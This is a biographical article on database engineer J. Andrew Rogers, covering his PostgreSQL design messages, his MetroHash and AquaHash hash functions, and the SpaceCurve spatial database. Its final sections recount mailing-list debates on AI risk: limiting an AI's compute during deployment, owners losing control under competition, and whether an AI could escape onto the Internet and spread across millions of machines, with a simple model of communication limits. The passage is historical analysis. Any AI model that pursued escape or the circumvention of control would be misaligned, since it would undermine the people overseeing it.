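# J. Andrew Rogers: database engineer, SpaceCurve founder and participant in early AGI mailing lists

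## Who is J. Andrew Rogers, and what work is on record outside SpaceCurve?

J. Andrew Rogers is a database engineer and the founder of SpaceCurve, a Seattle company that built a database for large, fast-moving streams of location data. In the 2000s Rogers also posted to three mailing lists, Extropians, SL4 and AGI, where people argued about future technology, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could handle the full range of problems people can. The public record of Rogers's career is uneven, consisting of technical messages, a blog, two pieces of free software, and press coverage that relies heavily on what Rogers and SpaceCurve's chief executive told reporters.

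That chief executive, John Slitz, said in Xconomy's *With $10M, SpaceCurve Readies ‘Third Generation’ Big Data Platform* (2013) that Rogers had spent nearly two decades as a consultant and troubleshooter on large databases, which would put the start in the 1990s. From February 2004 to October 2007, Rogers posted to technical lists from an address at Neopolitan. GeekWire reported in 2011 that Rogers had been the company's vice president of geospatial systems. Research for Google Earth led to the idea for SpaceCurve, and by 2010 Rogers and a small group of engineers were designing it. DBTA, a database trade magazine, listed Rogers as SpaceCurve's founder and chief technology officer beside an article of April 2015. Two hash functions (short programs that turn any data into a fixed-size number) followed, MetroHash in May 2015 and AquaHash in March 2019. The last dated activity is a change to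 MetroHash's code repository in August 2022.

### Databases and spatial indexes

A database stores records so that programs, often many at once, can find and change them. Most databases arrange the records as rows in tables and keep them on disk in fixed-size blocks. Fetching blocks is slow compared with almost everything else the machine does, so a good design fetches few of them.

Like the index of a book, a database index makes it possible to find an entry without reading the whole table. It is a sorted list of values, such as customer numbers, with the location of each row. Indexes are usually B-trees, which are shallow trees of sorted values in which each level narrows the search. Finding one row among a hundred million takes only a few steps.

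A spatial index finds records by their location. Without one, a database has to scan every record, according to UCGIS's *Spatial Indexing*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information science. Ordinary sorting works poorly for locations because a place has at least two coordinates and a sorted list has only one direction. A list of the world's cities sorted by longitude, for example, puts Tromsø next to Cape Town. Spatial databases therefore commonly store the smallest rectangle that encloses each road, storm or building. A search discards the rectangles that don't touch the area of interest, then checks the exact outlines of the objects in the rest. The best-known spatial index, the R-tree, groups neighbouring rectangles into larger ones, and groups those into still larger ones.

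### Messages to the PostgreSQL developers

PostgreSQL is a free database program whose developers discuss its design in public, by email. In *Index/Function organized table layout*, a thread from September and October 2003, Rogers signed as "James Rogers" and described running a PostgreSQL system that gained several million rows a month and had to stay online around the clock.

The problem was that PostgreSQL stores a table as a "heap", where rows can end up in an order unrelated to the order in which people ask for them. Rogers's standard case was a large set of time series. If a thousand sensors each send one reading a minute and a block holds a hundred rows, a hundred minutes of readings from one sensor are spread over a hundred blocks, each with ninety-nine rows the query doesn't need. If the table is sorted by sensor and then by time, the same readings fit into one or two blocks.

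The waste compounds because the database keeps recently used blocks in memory, and one query's useless rows push out blocks that another query needs. On one of Rogers's tables, a standard query missed the memory cache about 2,000 times on average, but hardly at all just after a re-sort. PostgreSQL's CLUSTER command could re-sort a table, but it didn't keep rows added later in order.

Rogers wanted to store the table as a B-tree, a design known from Oracle's commercial database. The index holds entire rows, ordered by primary key (the column or columns that identify a row), so there is no separate heap that can fall out of order.

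Tom Lane, a leading PostgreSQL developer, asked whether smarter management of the memory cache would solve the problem. Rogers answered that the cache was working sensibly, but each block held too few relevant rows. Lane's other objection was stronger. PostgreSQL had a clean interface for adding new kinds of index but none for adding new kinds of table. Worse, a B-tree moves its entries as new ones arrive, while much of PostgreSQL identified rows by their physical position. Hannu Krosing suggested a simpler approach: leave free space in every block and try to place new rows near their neighbours. Rogers thought that keeping track of the right blocks looked like "a nasty hack", but he agreed that rough proximity without strict order would bring much of the benefit.

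Rogers ended by offering to work on both table layout and the memory cache, and mentioned having built most of these features before in other software. Earlier in the thread, Rogers had also mentioned modifying the internals of commercial database engines. Rogers named no product or employer either time, so the only direct evidence for this part of the career is Rogers's own word. The quality of the discussion lends these claims some support, since Lane and Krosing argued over details of the design and Bruce Momjian, another senior developer, welcomed the offer.

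Eleven months later, PostgreSQL still lacked the feature. In *Re: Equivalent praxis to CLUSTERED INDEX?*, Rogers (2004) put it at the top of a personal wish list and reported having looked into building it and found that it needed an alternative heap system. The tables now had 50–100 million rows. Rogers could lock them for five or ten minutes at a quiet hour, but CLUSTER took far longer. As a workaround, Rogers used a home-made system that split a table into partitions, so that rows fell into roughly the right order as they arrived.

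Momjian asked how commercial vendors handled the problem. In a second message, Rogers explained Oracle's version and recalled queries that ran at least ten times faster on busy tables of tens of millions of rows, though he gave no measurements. The mechanism is sound, since the database fetches fewer blocks and the data takes up less memory. It helps in a narrow set of cases, chiefly huge numbers of small rows that people look up by primary key, and in a third message Rogers warned against using it for every table. The one visible result of the exchange was a revised entry for the project's to-do list, which Momjian (2004) posted in the same thread. The entry covered keeping tables clustered automatically, perhaps with a background process that would run when the system was quiet.

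This thread seems to have changed Rogers's position on whether a B-tree table can have any index besides its primary key. In 2003 and again in August 2004, Rogers held that it could not, because the rows keep moving. Magnus Hagander replied that Microsoft's SQL Server avoids this problem by storing each row's primary key in the second index instead of its position, so a search goes through two trees. In June 2006, Rogers (2006) explained the same method to another developer in *Re: Table clustering idea* and noted its drawback, slower access through every index but the first.

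That October, a researcher asked how to plug a new spatial index into PostgreSQL, and a developer recommended GiST. PostgreSQL's *GiST Indexes* (2009), a chapter of the manual, describes GiST as a balanced-tree template for building many kinds of index. Rogers (2006), in *Re: Interface of the R-tree in order to work with postgresql*, agreed that GiST suits R-trees but said that some other spatial indexes break its built-in assumptions. He advised anyone inventing a new type to read about the more general interface underneath as well. PostgreSQL's later development partly supports his point. Berkus (2012), in *Space-GiST*, discussed a forthcoming second template for trees that divide up space itself, whereas an R-tree groups the objects in it. Rogers signed the 2006 message as someone "also implementing new spatial indexes", an early sign of the interest behind SpaceCurve.

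Hackorum, an archive of the PostgreSQL lists, dates the last message from Neopolitan to 31 October 2007. In that message, *Re: Opportunity for a Radical Changes in Database Software*, Rogers (2007) responded to a question from Josh Berkus about small changes that might help PostgreSQL run entirely in memory. Rogers doubted that small changes would help much, because "a contrary assumption pervades the entire design". The assumption that data will be on disk shapes choices throughout a program. As in the complaint about GiST, Rogers traced a limit on performance to an assumption deep in the design.

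### MetroHash and AquaHash

The later work on record concerns a smaller component, the hash function. A hash function takes any piece of data, such as a word or a whole file, and computes a fixed-size number from it. The same input always gives the same number, so a program can use the number as a stand-in for the data, for instance to decide which slot of a table holds a record. There are more possible inputs than numbers, so some inputs must share a number, which programmers call a collision. Lockless Inc's *Creating a Fast Hash Function* explains that a well-chosen function makes colliding inputs hard to find, and that tolerating small correlations between input and output can make the function faster. Cryptographic hash functions also have to withstand an attacker who searches for collisions. Much everyday software faces no such attacker, so its hash functions can be designed for speed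 instead.

Rogers (2015) complained in *MetroHash*, a blog post of 27 May, that popular hash functions gave up too much speed, too much statistical quality, or both. Designing better ones by hand was "painful", so from 2012 Rogers had software generate, analyse and improve candidate functions, using nearly 100,000 hours of computing time. The software used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in whichever direction improves a score, to search for mathematical functions likely to lead to a good hash function. Rogers's description is too brief for anyone to repeat the search, but the finished functions are public and anyone can test them.

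Rogers reported that all of them passed SMHasher, Austin Appleby's test suite for hash functions, and compared their speed with that of Google's CityHash on a machine with an Intel Haswell processor:

| MetroHash version | Long inputs | Short inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 50% faster | 15% faster |
| 128-bit | 25% faster | 60% faster |
| 128-bit, using the processor's CRC (error-checking) instructions | 30% faster | 80% faster |

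These benchmarks are Rogers's own, run on the kind of processor for which the software had tuned the functions, and Rogers didn't try to make the functions portable. Other programmers still found them worth using. The source code of the 9front operating system includes Rogers (2015), *metrohash64.cpp*, with Rogers's copyright notice at the top. Scherba's *Python bindings for MetroHash, a fast non-cryptographic hash algorithm* made the functions available to Python programmers and credited the algorithm to J. Andrew Rogers.

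In the 2015 post, Rogers judged AES instructions, which are built into processors to speed up encryption, typically too slow for the amount of usable randomness they yield. Rogers's next hash function relied on them. *AquaHash* (2019), the project's description, puts its speed at 15 bytes per processor cycle on long inputs and at nearly twice that of other modern functions on short ones, as measured on Intel's newer Skylake design. AquaHash combines two algorithms that Rogers developed separately, one for each case. Speed on long inputs depends mainly on throughput, but most of the time on short inputs is spent starting and finishing, so a function tuned for long inputs can perform badly on short ones. The attribution to Rogers is secure because *Hashing*, a Python package that includes AquaHash, traces it to the GitHub account that also holds MetroHash and to a post on Rogers's blog dated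 6 March 2019, the same date as version 1.0.

That is the latest release with a firm date. In October 2018 Rogers called version 2.0 of MetroHash imminent, according to project notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The catalogue's 2024 data still list the repository as "MetroHash v1", last changed on 30 August 2022.

### Which records belong to this Rogers

The strongest evidence linking the SpaceCurve founder to the earlier messages is a GeekWire report. It names the founder as J. Andrew Rogers and the former employer as Neopolitan, and both names match the PostgreSQL messages of 2004 to 2007. Together with the spatial indexes of 2006, these matches leave no serious doubt that the founder wrote the messages.

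Identifying "James Rogers" as J. Andrew Rogers takes some inference. Both writers had come to PostgreSQL from Oracle, ran databases around the clock, wanted the same missing feature and believed at first that a B-tree table could have no second index. J. Andrew Rogers wrote in August 2004 that he had used PostgreSQL for "the last couple years", a period that includes the 2003 thread. Two different people could fit this description, but it would be a strange coincidence.

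The same inference connects the engineer to the debates about AI. *Progress, and One road or many to AI?* (Rogers, 2003), a message to SL4, came from the same email address as the PostgreSQL thread that began three weeks later, and both used the name James Rogers. In the message, Rogers reported progress on software for universal induction, Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weighs every program that fits the data and favours short ones. Fourteen months later, in *Structure of AI*, a message to Extropians, Rogers (2004) treated a workable form of that method as the central unsolved problem of general AI. By then the signature was "j. andrew rogers". The name changed in the same way on the database lists over the same period, so by far the most likely explanation is that one person adopted a new signature.

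The blog and the hash functions are very likely the work of the SpaceCurve founder, since the full name and the field match. Rogers does not mention SpaceCurve in the MetroHash post, but it appeared seven weeks after the DBTA article and deals with a kind of component that fast databases need.

The comments posted by "Andrew Rogers" on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, are probably J. Andrew Rogers's, though the evidence is weaker here. The undated comments cover the design of database engines, large geospatial systems and the physical assumptions behind models of AI risk, and few people write about all three. Xconomy also called SpaceCurve's founder "Andrew Rogers", without the initial. But the name is common, and the account's owner gives no employer or project that would confirm the identification.

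## What did SpaceCurve build, and what became of it?

SpaceCurve designed its database to take in millions of records a second, such as phone positions and weather readings, and to let users query them as they arrived. The company raised $16.2 million before the database's general release in December 2014. Public information about the company becomes scarce soon afterwards.

### The Google Earth account

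Rogers traced the idea to Google Earth. In Datanami's *Building a Better (Google) Earth*, an article about the 2014 release, he described the search for ways to lay weather, traffic and social media posts over the map. These layers looked live, but he said the team had worked around the system's limits: "we just fake it really brilliantly."

According to Datanami, Google's mix of databases could handle roughly 100 million objects, and Google expected to need trillions. In 2006 it consulted academic experts. By Rogers's account, they reported that an "index of reality" was possible in principle but would require solving four open problems in computer science. They could also prove that the result would look nothing like Bigtable, Google's own system for very large tables. Rogers told Datanami that he had "basically solved" the problems. The article doesn't name the problems or quote Google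 or the experts, so this part of the story rests on Rogers's word.

Accounts of Rogers's work on Google Earth also differ. Datanami calls him one of the Google engineers who worked on its first versions, while GeekWire said three years earlier only that he "did some research for Google Earth". Hill, in *Analyzing the real world with spatial big data*, wrote that he was "involved in" the systems behind it. The looser descriptions fit better with the messages Rogers sent from Neopolitan between 2004 and 2007. A consulting job at Google would reconcile all three accounts, but none of them mentions one. Datanami also calls him "Andrews" through most of the article, which is a reason to doubt its other details.

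The longest version of the story is *Crunching Time and Space to Turn it Into Usable Data* (2015), an unsigned and rather promotional insideHPC article. According to the article, Rogers assumed in 2005 that a large spatial database would be straightforward to build. He found no recent research on the subject, bought the literature going back to the 1970s and had the framework of a solution by 2007. Two years later he came across similar work from the 1980s, whose author had fast algorithms but had not worked out how to index rectangles and intervals. A patent application on indexing shapes, which Rogers filed in January 2008, supports part of this chronology.

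### Why location data is hard to divide

A database too big for one computer has to spread its records over several, called nodes. This is easy with customer records, because the database can sort them by customer number and give each node a range. A search for one customer then goes to one node. Places have no such natural order, so the database first needs a way to arrange them in a single line.

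One common method is Z-order numbering, given here as a general illustration, not as SpaceCurve's design. A map might have eight columns and eight rows, each numbered from 0 to 7 in binary. The method interleaves the binary digits of a cell's row and column, starting with the row. Cell (3,5) is in column 3 (011) and row 5 (101), so its number is 100111, which is 39.

The neighbour on the left, (2,5), becomes 38, so the two cells are next to each other in storage. But the neighbour on the right, (4,5), becomes 50, because moving from column 3 to column 4 changes all three binary digits, from 011 to 100, and the first digit has a high place value in the combined number.

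If four nodes share the 64 cells in numerical order, sixteen each, cells 38 and 39 are on the third node and cell 50 is on the fourth. A search around the edge between columns 3 and 4 therefore has to use both nodes. Other numbering schemes split the cells in different places, but none can keep every pair of neighbouring cells on the same node.

Shapes make this worse. A small storm over the centre of the map might touch cells (3,3), (4,3), (3,4) and (4,4), which are numbered 15, 26, 37 and 48 and stored on four different nodes. The database can put a copy of the storm in each cell, but then it must update four copies and remove duplicates from its answers. If it keeps only one copy, searches in the other three cells need another way to find it. A finer grid makes searches more selective but increases the number of cells each shape touches. Data also clusters in cities and moves during the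 day, so work that is divided evenly in the morning may be uneven by the evening.

### Rogers's sieve tree

*Spatial Sieve Tree* (Rogers, 2009), a patent application, gives the most exact description of Rogers's own approach. It begins with the faults of two standard indexes. In one, the R-tree, the rectangles that group objects can overlap, so a search may have to follow several branches. A few unusually large shapes can slow searches for everything else. Adding an object can also change rectangles further up the tree, which blocks other updates while the change is made.

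A quad-tree avoids overlap by cutting the map into quarters and cutting any crowded quarter again. However, it copies a shape into every cell the shape touches. As data accumulates, the cells shrink and the copies multiply, so people use quad-trees almost entirely for points.

Rogers kept the quad-tree's way of dividing space but chose the cell size for each shape based on the shape's own size. The database finds the smallest cell size that could hold the whole shape if the shape could slide around the map. It then stores the shape in every cell of that size that the shape touches in its real position.

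A shape that fits inside a cell can cross at most one cell boundary in each dimension, so it spans at most two cells per dimension. That means at most four copies on a flat map, eight in three dimensions and 2<sup>n</sup> in n dimensions. If the storm in the example is slightly narrower than a cell, it has four copies, and still has four after a million more objects arrive nearby.

Cell boundaries never move, so a program can calculate from a shape's coordinates which cells might hold it and read them without working down from the top of the tree. New cells can appear without locking the larger cell above them. The drawback is that a search has to check several sizes of cell, because a large shape and a small one at the same spot are stored at different levels. A search also has to deal with duplicates, and Rogers proposed a rule for this that takes little computation. When a search reads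 two adjacent cells, it ignores the objects that cross their shared edge in one of the two cells.

The granted patent, also called *Spatial Sieve Tree*, has a narrower first claim. It covers shapes that straddle a boundary and that the database stores in two or more cells, even though they would fit in one if moved. The limit on copies follows from geometry, but the speed of a database built this way has to be measured.

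### What the company disclosed

Bloor's *How do you map a sphere to a plane?* (2014), a short review by an analyst firm, links the patent to the product by listing "hyper-dimensional spatial sieves" as one of its four main components. The storage engine bypassed the operating system to save time. The database also arranged data along space-filling curves, such as Z-order, which pass through every cell of a grid. It could change the curve to suit the data.

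The fourth component was an extended version of Allen's interval algebra, a set of rules for how two intervals can relate. For example, one may end before the other begins, or lie inside it. A rectangle is a pair of intervals, one running east to west and the other north to south, so a question such as which storms touch a road can become a set of comparisons that many nodes make at once. Rogers told Datanami that SpaceCurve translated ordinary SQL, the standard database query language, into algebra, ran it in parallel and reassembled the answer, with the parallel work hidden from users.

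The use of space-filling curves is a little surprising, because Rogers had criticised them in public. Mike Atlas (2015), in *Geohashing vs R-tree*, asked the mailing list of GeoMesa, another system for large spatial data, to respond to the "harsh criticisms" of R-trees and space-filling curves in one of Rogers's blog posts. Bloor's explanation is that a single fixed curve suits only the uses its designer had in mind, and that SpaceCurve avoided this limitation by changing curves. Chris (2015) replied to Atlas that the list would welcome ideas for handling "non-point geometries better", so others in the field evidently had difficulty with shapes too.

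SpaceCurve indexed records on arrival instead of collecting them into batches. Slitz told Xconomy that the system determined where to store a record as it came in, so queries could use it at once. Rogers explained why in his April 2015 DBTA article, *The Internet of Things Heralds a New Kind of Spatial Database*. Many large systems answer quickly only if the data is static, slow-moving or small enough to fit in memory, while a sensor reading can lose its value within five minutes or even five seconds.

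The geometry engine treated the Earth's surface as curved. On a flat map, the straight line between two places at 45° north follows that latitude. If they are 90 degrees of longitude apart, the shortest line over the globe reaches almost 55° north, about 1,000 kilometres from the flat one. A database that uses the wrong line can put a town on the wrong side of a border. Rogers told Datanami that the engine guaranteed a precision of one part per trillion throughout a calculation. For the Earth's circumference, that is about 0.04 millimetres, far finer than any phone's location reading, but the extra digits could help keep rounding errors small over a long chain of operations.

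Rogers also claimed that SpaceCurve's database could run joins quickly in parallel. A join matches records from two collections, and a spatial join matches them by location, for example every phone with the storm above it. If the phones and the storms are on different nodes, the database has to move a lot of data before it can compare them. In the doctoral thesis *High Performance Spatial and Spatio-temporal Data Processing*, Ray (2015) reported that spatial joins took a long time even on moderate amounts of data and that traditional parallel databases handled them poorly. Rogers said the company had at least one patent pending on its join method. The sieve tree patent covers storage and doesn't describe the join method.

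Datanami reported that each node could take in hundreds of thousands of GeoJSON documents per second while running queries. GeoJSON is a text format for recording places and shapes and information about them, such as an earthquake's position and magnitude.

### Were the claims ever tested?

A SpaceCurve tutorial with output from September 2014 confirms that the product existed. It explains how to load earthquake data into version 1.2 on a trial virtual machine, query it and pass it to Hadoop, a popular system for processing large files. According to the tutorial, a single export ran only as fast as one SpaceCurve node and one Hadoop node allowed, so users who wanted a parallel export had to divide the globe into cells and send a query for each.

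SpaceCurve made its boldest performance claim in 2013, when GeekWire reported that the company had announced a record for taking in and analysing streaming data, at millions of records per second and "petabytes of data per day". The test used tweets averaging 2,500 bytes. At that size, one petabyte a day is 400 billion records, or about 4.6 million per second, so the two figures are at least consistent.

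GeekWire's report of the announcement doesn't give the number of nodes, which is needed to judge how efficient the system was. Humio (2022), a company that made software for searching computer logs, reported a petabyte a day on 45 nodes with 96 processor cores each. That is also a vendor's own claim, and the software built no index, but it does include the hardware. Tweets were also an easy test, because a tweet's location is usually a single point, which can't straddle two cells. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the system handled polygons, which Rogers considered the hard part.

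The coverage includes no independent benchmark. Bloor's analyst found a demonstration extremely impressive, though that isn't equivalent to a test, and wrote that nobody had yet run the system at the planned scale of thousands of nodes. The nearest thing to an outside evaluation came from a customer, Via Informatics, which analysed location data from phones and social networks. SpaceCurve (2015) announced that Via had compared all the alternatives on the market and found that only SpaceCurve met its needs, but gave no measurements. Via handled hundreds of millions of events a day, which averages less than 12,000 per second, a small fraction of what SpaceCurve said one node could manage.

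### The alternatives

Xconomy named PostGIS and Oracle Spatial as SpaceCurve's most obvious competitors. PostGIS is a free extension that adds maps and shapes to PostgreSQL, and Oracle Spatial does the same for Oracle. UCGIS explains that both group objects by their enclosing rectangles. A PostGIS developer recalled on the podcast Postgres FM that they had a working version within two months because PostgreSQL already supplied the indexing machinery. SpaceCurve instead built every layer for spatial data, which took years.

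In the DBTA article, Rogers argued that spatial add-ons suited small, slowly changing collections, and that a single sensor source could produce far more data in a day than the add-ons' indexes were designed to handle. He didn't expect the new databases to replace the old ones. That seems a fair division of the market, though it limited SpaceCurve to customers who had outgrown a free, well-established product.

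By 2025 and 2026, open-source engines such as Apache Sedona could run spatial queries across many machines. Sedona's community had also launched a database called SedonaDB, according to Wherobots, which sells related software. Iceberg, an open standard for large tables that different programs can share, had added spatial data types. CockroachDB, a database that spreads its data over many nodes, had offered PostGIS-compatible features since 2020, as Cockroach Labs' *How we built scalable spatial data and spatial indexing in CockroachDB* (2020) describes.

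### Money, customers and the end of the trail

Fundable's *SpaceCurve*, an entry in a database of start-ups, says the company was founded in 2009, while Datanami's account implies 2010. Rogers moved it from Silicon Valley to Seattle around 2010 because, as he told GeekWire, famous companies in the Valley "suck all of the oxygen out of the room" when a small firm tries to hire engineers. At the time of the 2011 investment, SpaceCurve had six people and expected to sell to mobile advertisers and companies that collect data.

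Slitz, who had worked at IBM and Novell, became chief executive late in 2011, and Rogers served as chief technology officer. *SpaceCurve Hires Development VP* (2012) reported a new round of funding and the arrival of Charlie Barbour from Microsoft to lead development. The money came mainly from Reed Elsevier Ventures, Divergent Ventures and, from August 2012, Triage Ventures:

| Date | Amount announced | Total to date | Staff | Source |
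|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1.5 million | just over $2.5 million | 6 | GeekWire |
| February 2012 | $2.7 million | not given | not given | *SpaceCurve Hires Development VP* |
| August 2012 | $3.5 million | just over $6 million | 12 | GeekWire |
| June 2013 | $10 million | $16.2 million | 17 | Xconomy |

The last three amounts add up to exactly $16.2 million, so the $2.7 million probably includes the money raised by 2011.

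The product's release was repeatedly delayed. In 2011 Rogers planned to release it in 2012. When the August 2012 funding came in, SpaceCurve (2012) promised the first products for early 2013, but by June 2013 the date had moved to the third quarter. Slitz told Xconomy that the company was talking to fifty potential customers and considered a dozen of them likely to buy. He said the system was meant for clusters of at least 1,000 nodes and was unsuited to public clouds because moving so much data would take too long.

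Slitz left on 8 May 2014 and Rogers took over as chief executive. GeekWire reported the change along with an unspecified number of layoffs. The company said it was filling new positions "better aligned with our strategic direction". By December it had about 40 employees and a new chief executive, Dane Coyer, who had held senior posts at IBM, Loral and Lockheed Martin.

SpaceCurve made its platform generally available on 16 December 2014, according to Intelligence Community News' *SpaceCurve announces first spatial data platform to transform space and time*. According to SpaceCurve's *Spatial Data Platform Transforms Space and Time into Real-Time Operational Intelligence*, the product now ran on customers' own machines or in the cloud. This was a clear change from what Slitz had said eighteen months earlier. SpaceCurve's partners were the mapping company Esri, the defence contractor L-3 and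 AirSage, which sold anonymous data on phone movements. GIS Resources' *SpaceCurve Announces Spatial Data Platform for Real-Time Operational Intelligence* named Socrata, Dyn, Via Informatics and IMS as customers.

AirSage's data came closest to the scale Rogers had in mind. Hill reported 50 to 250 readings a day from each of more than 100 million devices, or at least 5 billion readings a day. Dyn, which managed internet traffic for other companies, described its work with SpaceCurve as research into new approaches. In the press release, Socrata said only that it was pleased to be working with SpaceCurve and excited about the platform's potential.

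Rogers was still chief technology officer in April 2015, and no later report of a sale, a closure or new funding has surfaced. Built In, a directory of technology companies, has an undated *SpaceCurve* entry that lists six employees but gives the founding year as 1970. Fundable lists the company as private, with one to ten employees and the $10 million round as its most recent. These entries suggest that the company shrank, but they don't show whether it closed. On the discussion site Hacker News, the profile for an account called jandrewrogers describes its owner as a designer of "bespoke analytical database engines" with a knowledge of geospatial and sensor data, and doesn't mention SpaceCurve.

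## How did Rogers come to the mailing lists, and what did Rogers say about AI risk?

In his known messages, Rogers does not explain why he joined the lists. In the earliest, dated 5 September 2000, he enters an argument already under way in an Extropians thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

Extropians was the Extropy Institute's mailing list, for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. One regular was Eugene Leitl, whose dense posts baffled some readers. Rogers claimed to understand him perfectly. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted to build a safe AGI. Yudkowsky also started SL4, a list for people who already took drastic technological change for granted. In an invitation, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he warned that the list was meant more for advanced topics than for "rehashing the basics".

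The AGI list was for people trying to build artificial general intelligence, among them the researcher Ben Goertzel, and some of its members were also on SL4. FoRK, short for Friends of Rohit Khare, was a circle of programmers and internet entrepreneurs who swapped news and opinions.

Rogers's known posts to the Extropians list run from that first message to *Structure of AI* on 21 November 2004, and those to SL4 run from 23 October 2002 to 10 April 2004. The dates of Rogers's posts to the AGI list are unclear, and no FoRK message by Rogers has been found.

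### Intelligence as a substitute for force

Rogers joined a thread about whether intelligent beings would still compete. Brent Allsop thought they would stop, because once anyone can make progress deliberately, growth anywhere benefits everyone. Rogers answered that the competition would be just as fierce but would mostly move out of the physical world. In Rogers's view, a competitor that can forecast the results of its actions will prefer subtle moves that take little effort to brute force, and will abandon a losing position early.

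Leitl argued that forecasts are unreliable when everyone else is also planning, since each new plan changes the situation the others were trying to predict. Leitl also argued that plenty of unintelligent agents, such as plagues and pests, still win by force. Rogers conceded much of the second point but thought whole systems were easier to predict than the individuals in them.

Rogers used warfare as his model. An army that knows which of ten hills the enemy is on needs a tenth of the shells it would need if it had to shell all ten. He described heavy armour as a similar hedge against unforeseen weapons. He expected the force needed to beat a well-informed opponent to grow geometrically, and ended by mentioning the "(rather obvious) consequences of unleashing an AI on the world".

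Presumably Rogers meant that an AI could defeat opponents with far greater resources. That follows only if the AI can both gather the information and act on it. His example was the Gulf War, but the better-informed side also had better aircraft, so it is hard to say how much of the victory was due to information.

### Deployment first

A month later Yudkowsky complained on Extropians that Leitl seemed to expect disaster from every route to superhuman intelligence. Rogers thought Leitl had a point. Most plans he had seen covered developing an AI but barely covered deploying it, which he called "grossly negligent". He wanted developers to prepare as if for a military operation, with many contingency plans. If the AI was ready before those plans, he thought developers should put hard limits on its computing resources until the plans were ready.

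Rogers saw no reason why an AI's growth couldn't be controlled, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everything else. Rogers thought a limited AI would still be very useful, and could earn enough money and invent enough technology to start moving people off the planet. Rogers wanted to be watching from "a very safe distance" before anyone released an unlimited one.

Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's director, found this unrealistic. He expected hackers and scientists to create many AIs within twenty years at most, with no "Turing Police" (a fictional force that hunts AIs) to contain them. He also dismissed the idea of getting into space in that time, and denied that the institute planned the careless deployment Rogers had described.

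In reply, Rogers rejected policing and regulation too, both on principle and because he thought they would be useless. He worried that inventors seldom decide what happens to their inventions. He argued that technologies had historically followed the wishes of people with money and power, such as governments, far more often than those of the scientists. He expected AI to improve fairly slowly, and thought governments might race to expand their own AIs as fast as they could without losing control of them.

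This position has a gap. If Rogers was right about the race, a developer that limits its AI will fall behind one that doesn't, and without regulation nobody can make every developer accept the limits. Rogers himself described much of this problem on SL4 in April 2004, when Elias Sinderson asked whether anyone could control a successful AI project.

Rogers answered that an AI, like money, has no value unless its owner uses it. Stronger AI is worth more, but it is also cheap to build and easy to steal, so competitors soon appear. An owner who keeps the AI secret and restrained will lose the lead to somebody more aggressive, while one who expands it as fast as possible will keep the lead, but the AI will soon become too strong to control. Rogers said that either way, the owner loses control "sooner than later".

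This is a better argument than the one from 2000, because it explains why even a careful developer might give up the precautions. It depends heavily on AI being cheap to build. If building a strong system takes resources that only a few organisations have, those few could at least try to agree on limits and check one another, though theft would still be a problem. Rogers's point here was about competition, and he added that he considered AI more technically controllable than some others on the list did.

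Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took the opposite view of government. In his *SIAI critique*, posted to the AGI and SL4 lists in 2003, he faulted the Singularity Institute for neglecting the political process. He favoured allowing AI under regulation. Rogers's own account of the race is a good argument for Hibbard's policy.

Yudkowsky disagreed about speed. In a message about Goertzel, who also expected slow growth, Yudkowsky suggested that it made sense to "overdesign" for a very fast rise even if others thought it unlikely. By December 2004, Yudkowsky was calling gradual improvement by human programmers "a nice fantasy" because it left out recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and uses each gain to make the next. On that view, there may be no time to write the contingency plans that Rogers wanted.

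### Could an AI spread over the Internet?

In one common picture of a fast rise, an AI escaped onto the Internet and took over millions of computers. In May 2001 Yudkowsky argued that if people can write programs that run on many machines, a mature AI that started on a tightly connected cluster could adapt itself to the Internet, or even to "a galactic abacus". He thought neither slow connections nor firewalls would be a serious obstacle.

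Rogers agreed about firewalls, since there were plenty of unprotected machines, but he thought the connections between machines would limit an AI. Adding computers to a shared task improves performance up to a point, then reduces it. That peak comes earlier when the network is slow or the problem is complex. Rogers believed that an AI on the Internet would peak "very early indeed", and that a clever AI would work this out and stay where it was. He said that anyone could prove such limits with pencil and paper, and asked how an AI would get round them "without invoking magic".

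The message contains no proof, but a simple model shows the effect. Suppose a job takes one computer *W* seconds, *n* computers share it equally, and each of them adds *d* seconds of communication. The total time is

*T* = *W*/*n* + *dn*,

which is shortest when *n* is the square root of *W*/*d*. If the job takes 10,000 seconds and the delay on a local network is a ten-thousandth of a second, the best number is 10,000 computers, and they finish in two seconds. On the Internet, with a delay of a tenth of a second, the best number is about 316, and they need about 63 seconds. Using 10,000 computers there would take 1,001 seconds, nearly all of it communication.

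However, *d* depends on how the program divides the work. If the computers exchange results only one five-hundredth as often, the 10,000 machines on the Internet finish in three seconds. But each machine then spends most of its time working from out-of-date results, which harms some tasks much more than others. So a proof of this kind rules out one way of organising the computation, but a cleverer program might be able to use another.

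Decentralised AI training relies on this freedom. Computers in different places train copies of a model separately and only occasionally combine what they have learned. In *Import AI 410*, Clark reports $50 million in funding for distributed training. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, partly on machines scattered around the world. Those machines generated attempts at problems, which did not require constant communication between them, and a central group of machines used the results to update the model.

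Such runs show that slow links don't rule out useful work on a large AI. They also support part of Rogers's case, since engineers had to reorganise the training to reduce communication, and the largest developers still pack their chips into buildings with very fast internal connections. Rogers was also writing about running an AI, and a single chain of thought is harder to divide than a training run because each step depends on the one before. Rogers's argument therefore works well against a single AI spread across the Internet, but poorly against one that avoids this difficulty by putting a complete copy of itself on each sufficiently large machine and having the copies exchange conclusions, much as people do by email.

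An AI could also rise quickly without using other people's computers. Yudkowsky later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, that a well-designed mind would need less data and fewer computing operations than a human one. If so, the AI could improve a great deal on the cluster where it started.

### Brains and parallel machines

Rogers's limits applied to particular arrangements of hardware, and he didn't think they ruled out machine intelligence. Earlier that May he had challenged Jim Fehlinger to name anything that evolvable, brain-like hardware could do and software couldn't. Fehlinger asked him to name just one of nature's trillions of examples that anyone had reproduced in software. Rogers replied that people had also taken a long time to learn to fly, and that a fair comparison would require a processor able to make proper use of as many transistors as the brain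 has neurons. His reply answers the claim that the task is impossible, but doesn't indicate how long it would take.

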